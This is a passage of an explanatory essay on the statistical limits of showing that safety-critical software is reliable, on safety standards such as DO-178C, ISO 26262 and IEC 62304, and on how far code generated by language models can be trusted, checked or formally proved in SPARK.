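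Fixing faults as they appear and predicting the failure rate from the trend can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Testing removes the faults that often cause errors and leaves those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

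Using several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, and a team that assumed independence would believe the system to be over 300 times more reliable than it is. Shared failures occurred both in Knight and Leveson's experiment and in its repetition with AI agents.

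Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing at their target failure rate should take an expected 16 days to produce a failure. If the system receives one input an hour, the expected time is almost 32 years. They doubt that this exception helps much, because systems with few inputs usually take longer to process each one.

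### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no earlier opinion of a program should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another ten without one is 99%, but the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer who started with a favourable opinion of the program could be more confident. But to believe after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will typically run for a million hours before failing, the observer must essentially have believed it before the test began.

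One possible reason to think well of a program is that the method that produced it has a good record. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A language model that has written 100 pump routines, all correct, therefore has an expected success rate of 101/102, or 99%. That leaves about a 1% chance that the next routine has a fault, and the record doesn't show how often that fault would cause a failure.

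The calculation also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. They ask whether, even within aviation, building an automatic landing system is like building a system that carries out the pilot's steering commands. The same question arises when a team moves from writing routines for one pump to writing them for another.

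In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message was still valid, although fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. For example, 10,000 simulations running at 1,000 times normal speed would cover three billion hours in under two weeks. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the oracle. If there is even a small chance that both would miss a certain kind of failure, running more simulated hours does not reduce that chance.

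They also pointed out that Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper set no fixed limit on the reliability a team can show, though others had often cited it for a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence the team wants. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are a very different case from a national air traffic control network.

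### Combining several kinds of evidence

A team usually has evidence besides test results, such as a proof, a record of careful reviews or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini agree that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one alone, but calculate that the gain is modest. Good results from earlier products give only moderate confidence in a new one, and a long test without failures then raises it somewhat further, but neither comes close to showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

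There is a better way to use proofs and reviews, which look for faults and don't measure how often the faults cause failures. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, argue that such evidence supports a different claim, namely that the program has no faults at all. Let *P* be the probability that it is fault-free, and *f* its chance of failing on each demand if it isn't. The chance that it gets through *T* demands without a failure is:

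*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *f*)ᵀ

For large *T* the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. A program that is 99% likely to be fault-free therefore has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long people use it. A limit on the failure rate alone can't provide this, as their examples show:

| System | Demands in its lifetime | No failure ever, if *f* is 1 in 1,000 | If *f* is 1 in 10 million | If *f* is 1 in a billion |
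|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | 60 | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Flight-critical system, 400 aircraft | 3.6 million | About 0% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | About 0% | About 0% | 5% |

Bertolino and Strigini consider a high *P* plausible for a very simple program that has been extensively checked, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They also consider it plausible for a narrow claim backed by a proof, such as the claim that the program never gets stuck. They would estimate *P* from how many similar programs turned out to be fault-free, but found that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics. Thirteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there were still no records of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

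An accuracy rate for generated code, measured on similar tasks with thorough checks, is a statistic of this kind, but it would have to be very high to be useful. If all 100 routines in a sample are correct, the team can say with 95% confidence that the model writes at least 97% of such routines correctly. A device with 20 such routines could then have as little as a 54% chance of being fault-free (0.97²⁰), assuming faults in different routines are unrelated.

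Realistic tests remain worthwhile even when *P* is high, because *P* doesn't measure how bad the program would be if it contained a fault. The fault in Ariane 5's guidance system was certain to destroy the rocket, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

### A separate safeguard

Another answer is to design the system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from complex software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which safety-critical software was never credited with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs greater reliability, a separate mechanism has to provide it.

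A pump could have a small independent circuit that measures the flow and closes a valve if it exceeds 10 mL per hour. Suppose the main software exceeds the limit once in 1,000 days of use, and the circuit fails to close the valve once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If those failures are unrelated, an excessive flow reaches the patient about once in a million days. The team can demonstrate each figure separately, and the circuit is simple enough to examine completely.

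The safeguard covers only the hazard it was built for. The earlier conversion mistake ran the pump 25 times too fast, at 7.5 mL per hour, which the circuit would allow. The safeguard must also share as little as possible with the main software. If one model wrote both from the same mistaken specification, both could have the wrong limit. Safeguards can also have to meet extreme reliability targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system proposed for one new type of British reactor was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a target 100 times stricter than that for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

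### The case against software failure rates

Some engineers think it is a mistake to give software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor argue that hardware wears out at random but software doesn't, so applying hardware statistics to software relies on unjustified assumptions and leads to overconfidence. They accept this approach only in special cases, such as a simple safety interlock that stores no data.

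They prefer the approach used for airliner software and point to its results. By 2021, 27,012 commercial jets were in service. In almost 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the aviation standard and failed to meet its requirements. The software-related accidents they describe came from flaws in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down when a sensor failed, as specified.

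If each of 27,000 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would take about 37 years to reach three billion hours, so the industry's experience is approaching the amount the calculation calls for. But the hours are spread over many different programs and versions, so they support the industry's overall way of working more than any one product. The record also took decades of flights to build up, and Littlewood and Strigini had said in 1993 that this was the only way to get such evidence. It comes largely from software that people wrote, and generated code may contain different mistakes.

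Tudor's company sells verification tools, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that the field should move to formal methods. The counter and leap-day examples still show that a test record can mislead, but they don't show that probability is useless for describing the remaining uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the debate over which practices are best is itself about how likely each one is to deliver safe software.

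### What standards ask for instead

The aviation standard is DO-178C. It warns developers not to assign failure rates to software, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". It requires evidence about how a team developed and checked the program, and the amount depends on the harm a failure could do. Littlewood and Strigini object that this replaces a target nobody can demonstrate with a method that doesn't demonstrate it either. Standards for cars and medical devices take a broadly similar approach:

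| | DO-178C (aircraft) | ISO 26262 (cars) | IEC 62304 (medical devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most demanding class | Level A: failure could be catastrophic | ASIL D: highest risk after weighing severity, exposure and controllability | Class C: failure could cause death or serious injury |
| Tracing | From system requirements to code and tests | Between safety requirements, design and tests | Between requirements, tests and risk controls |
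| Coverage | Set by level | Recommended by level | No fixed measure |
| Tools | Qualification under DO-330 | Confidence level, then qualification if needed | Planned and controlled by the manufacturer |

Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer must classify its software by assuming that the software will fail and assessing how much harm would follow, taking into account any safeguards outside the software. Software for a pump that could deliver a fatal overdose would be in Class C unless an independent safeguard reduced the risk.

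Under DO-178C, engineers break the system's requirements down into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. They record links from every requirement to its code and from every piece of code back to a requirement. They write the tests from the requirements rather than from the code. For the pump, they would test the five-second deadline, which would catch the late alarm.

The team then measures which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there, like the earlier line that restarts the pump when air clears.

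Level C software needs statement coverage, and Level B also needs coverage of both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which tests show that each condition can change the outcome of a decision by itself. Take this line:

```c
if (air || blocked) stop_pump();
```

One test with air in the line and one with neither air nor a blockage cover both outcomes, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to check for blockages. MC/DC also requires a test in which the line is blocked and contains no air.

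### Is the model a tool to check or to trust?

Developers can use a language model to draft code and then carry out every required check on the result, or they can trust its output and skip some of those checks. DO-178C requires a team to qualify a tool (show that it is dependable enough for the job) only if the tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output.

DO-330 sets out five levels of rigour for qualifying a tool. A tool that writes Level A code which nobody verifies needs the strictest, TQL-1. This involves much the same work as developing Level A software, including requirements for the tool, a traceable design and thorough tests. A large language model seems unlikely to meet those demands, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can trace one of them to a requirement such as "divide the dose by the concentration".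 A supplier may also replace the model within months.

ISO 26262 leads to a similar choice. A team assesses whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product, and how likely later checks are to catch that error. If they are very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. A model can therefore write code for a car without being qualified if the checks are good enough to find its mistakes.

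Comparing language models with compilers supports checking a model's output at least as carefully as a compiler's. Supporters of generated code often make this comparison. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) reports a version that came up repeatedly at a conference for AI engineers: programmers once distrusted high-level languages and now distrust language models, but in future nobody will need to look at code. Aircraft developers, however, run their tests on the compiled program rather than simply trusting the compiler, and for Level A they also investigate compiled code that doesn't correspond directly to the source. A compiler also starts from a language with a defined meaning, whereas a request to a model, such as "remove duplicates", can be ambiguous.

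The same distinction applies to models that review code. A model whose review is in addition to the required human review needs no qualification. If a team skips the human review because the model found nothing, the model becomes a verification tool that could miss an error. Such tools usually face lighter demands than code generators, but the team still has to show that the tool works as intended. That would be hard to show for the judges described earlier, which accepted some wrong programs and rejected many correct ones.

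A model can draft requirements and tests as well as code, but people have to verify the requirements and tests too. For Level A software, many checks must be independent, meaning that someone other than the author does them. If one model writes the code, the tests and the review, all three may share a misunderstanding. Full verification also takes away much of the time saved by generating code, since writing the code is only one part of the work.

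Recent regulatory documents on AI often cover products that contain a model, rather than software written by one. FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices, such as those that read medical images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's November 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI covers AI in aviation systems, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers AI in road vehicles. A finished pump routine contains no model, even if a model wrote it. It is ordinary medical software, so the manufacturer has to meet the ordinary requirements and can't use the model as an excuse for a fault.

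### One vendor's answer: GNAT Foundry

AdaCore, which sells programming tools for safety-critical software, markets one way to use generated code without having to trust the model. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, presents GNAT Foundry, a product that combines generated code with requirements and with proofs in SPARK. SPARK is a version of the Ada programming language in which programmers can write contracts like the one for `safe_rate`. The company's slogan is that GNAT Foundry "proves every line".

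The meaning of that slogan depends on the property proved. AdaCore's *July 2026 Digest* (2026) describes three levels of proof that SPARK users call Silver, Gold and Platinum. Silver proves that the program has no run-time errors, such as memory errors. Gold and Platinum also prove properties specific to the program, and Platinum proves the most. AdaCore, which sells SPARK, reports that customers have found up to 70% fewer defects in Silver code than in C and C++, which is a best-case figure. The company also says that AI does not replace human judgement or accountability.

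AdaCore's own trials suggest that models manage Silver proofs more easily than fuller ones. In a trial on a simulated Mars rover, an agent proved the Silver level unaided and wrote the contracts for Gold, but had mixed results in proving them. In another trial, an agent automatically translated part of a drone software system from C++ to SPARK, but AdaCore's engineer said the automatic proof went "not very far". The drone system had no comprehensive requirements.

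AdaCore's best reported result came where a precise specification already existed. *Content by M. Anthony Aiello* describes how AI wrote and proved Platinum-level code for three standard cryptographic methods without human guidance. The specifications came from the US National Security Agency in a formal language. Few medical devices start with anything so exact. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, part of its process for car software, argues that engineers can write requirements in SPARK, which would help provide such specifications. Someone would still have to check that those requirements were right.

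Work from outside the company shows a similar pattern. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, including encryption and a messaging client. AdaCore's GNATprove tool verified 49,280 proof obligations. The proofs established that selected basic components compute the right results and that the rest of the code is free of run-time errors.

A Silver proof would catch one real weakness in the pump's alarm routine. The counter of blocked readings could in principle grow too large to store, so a programmer would have to cap it. The routine would then pass, and the alarm would still sound after ten seconds.
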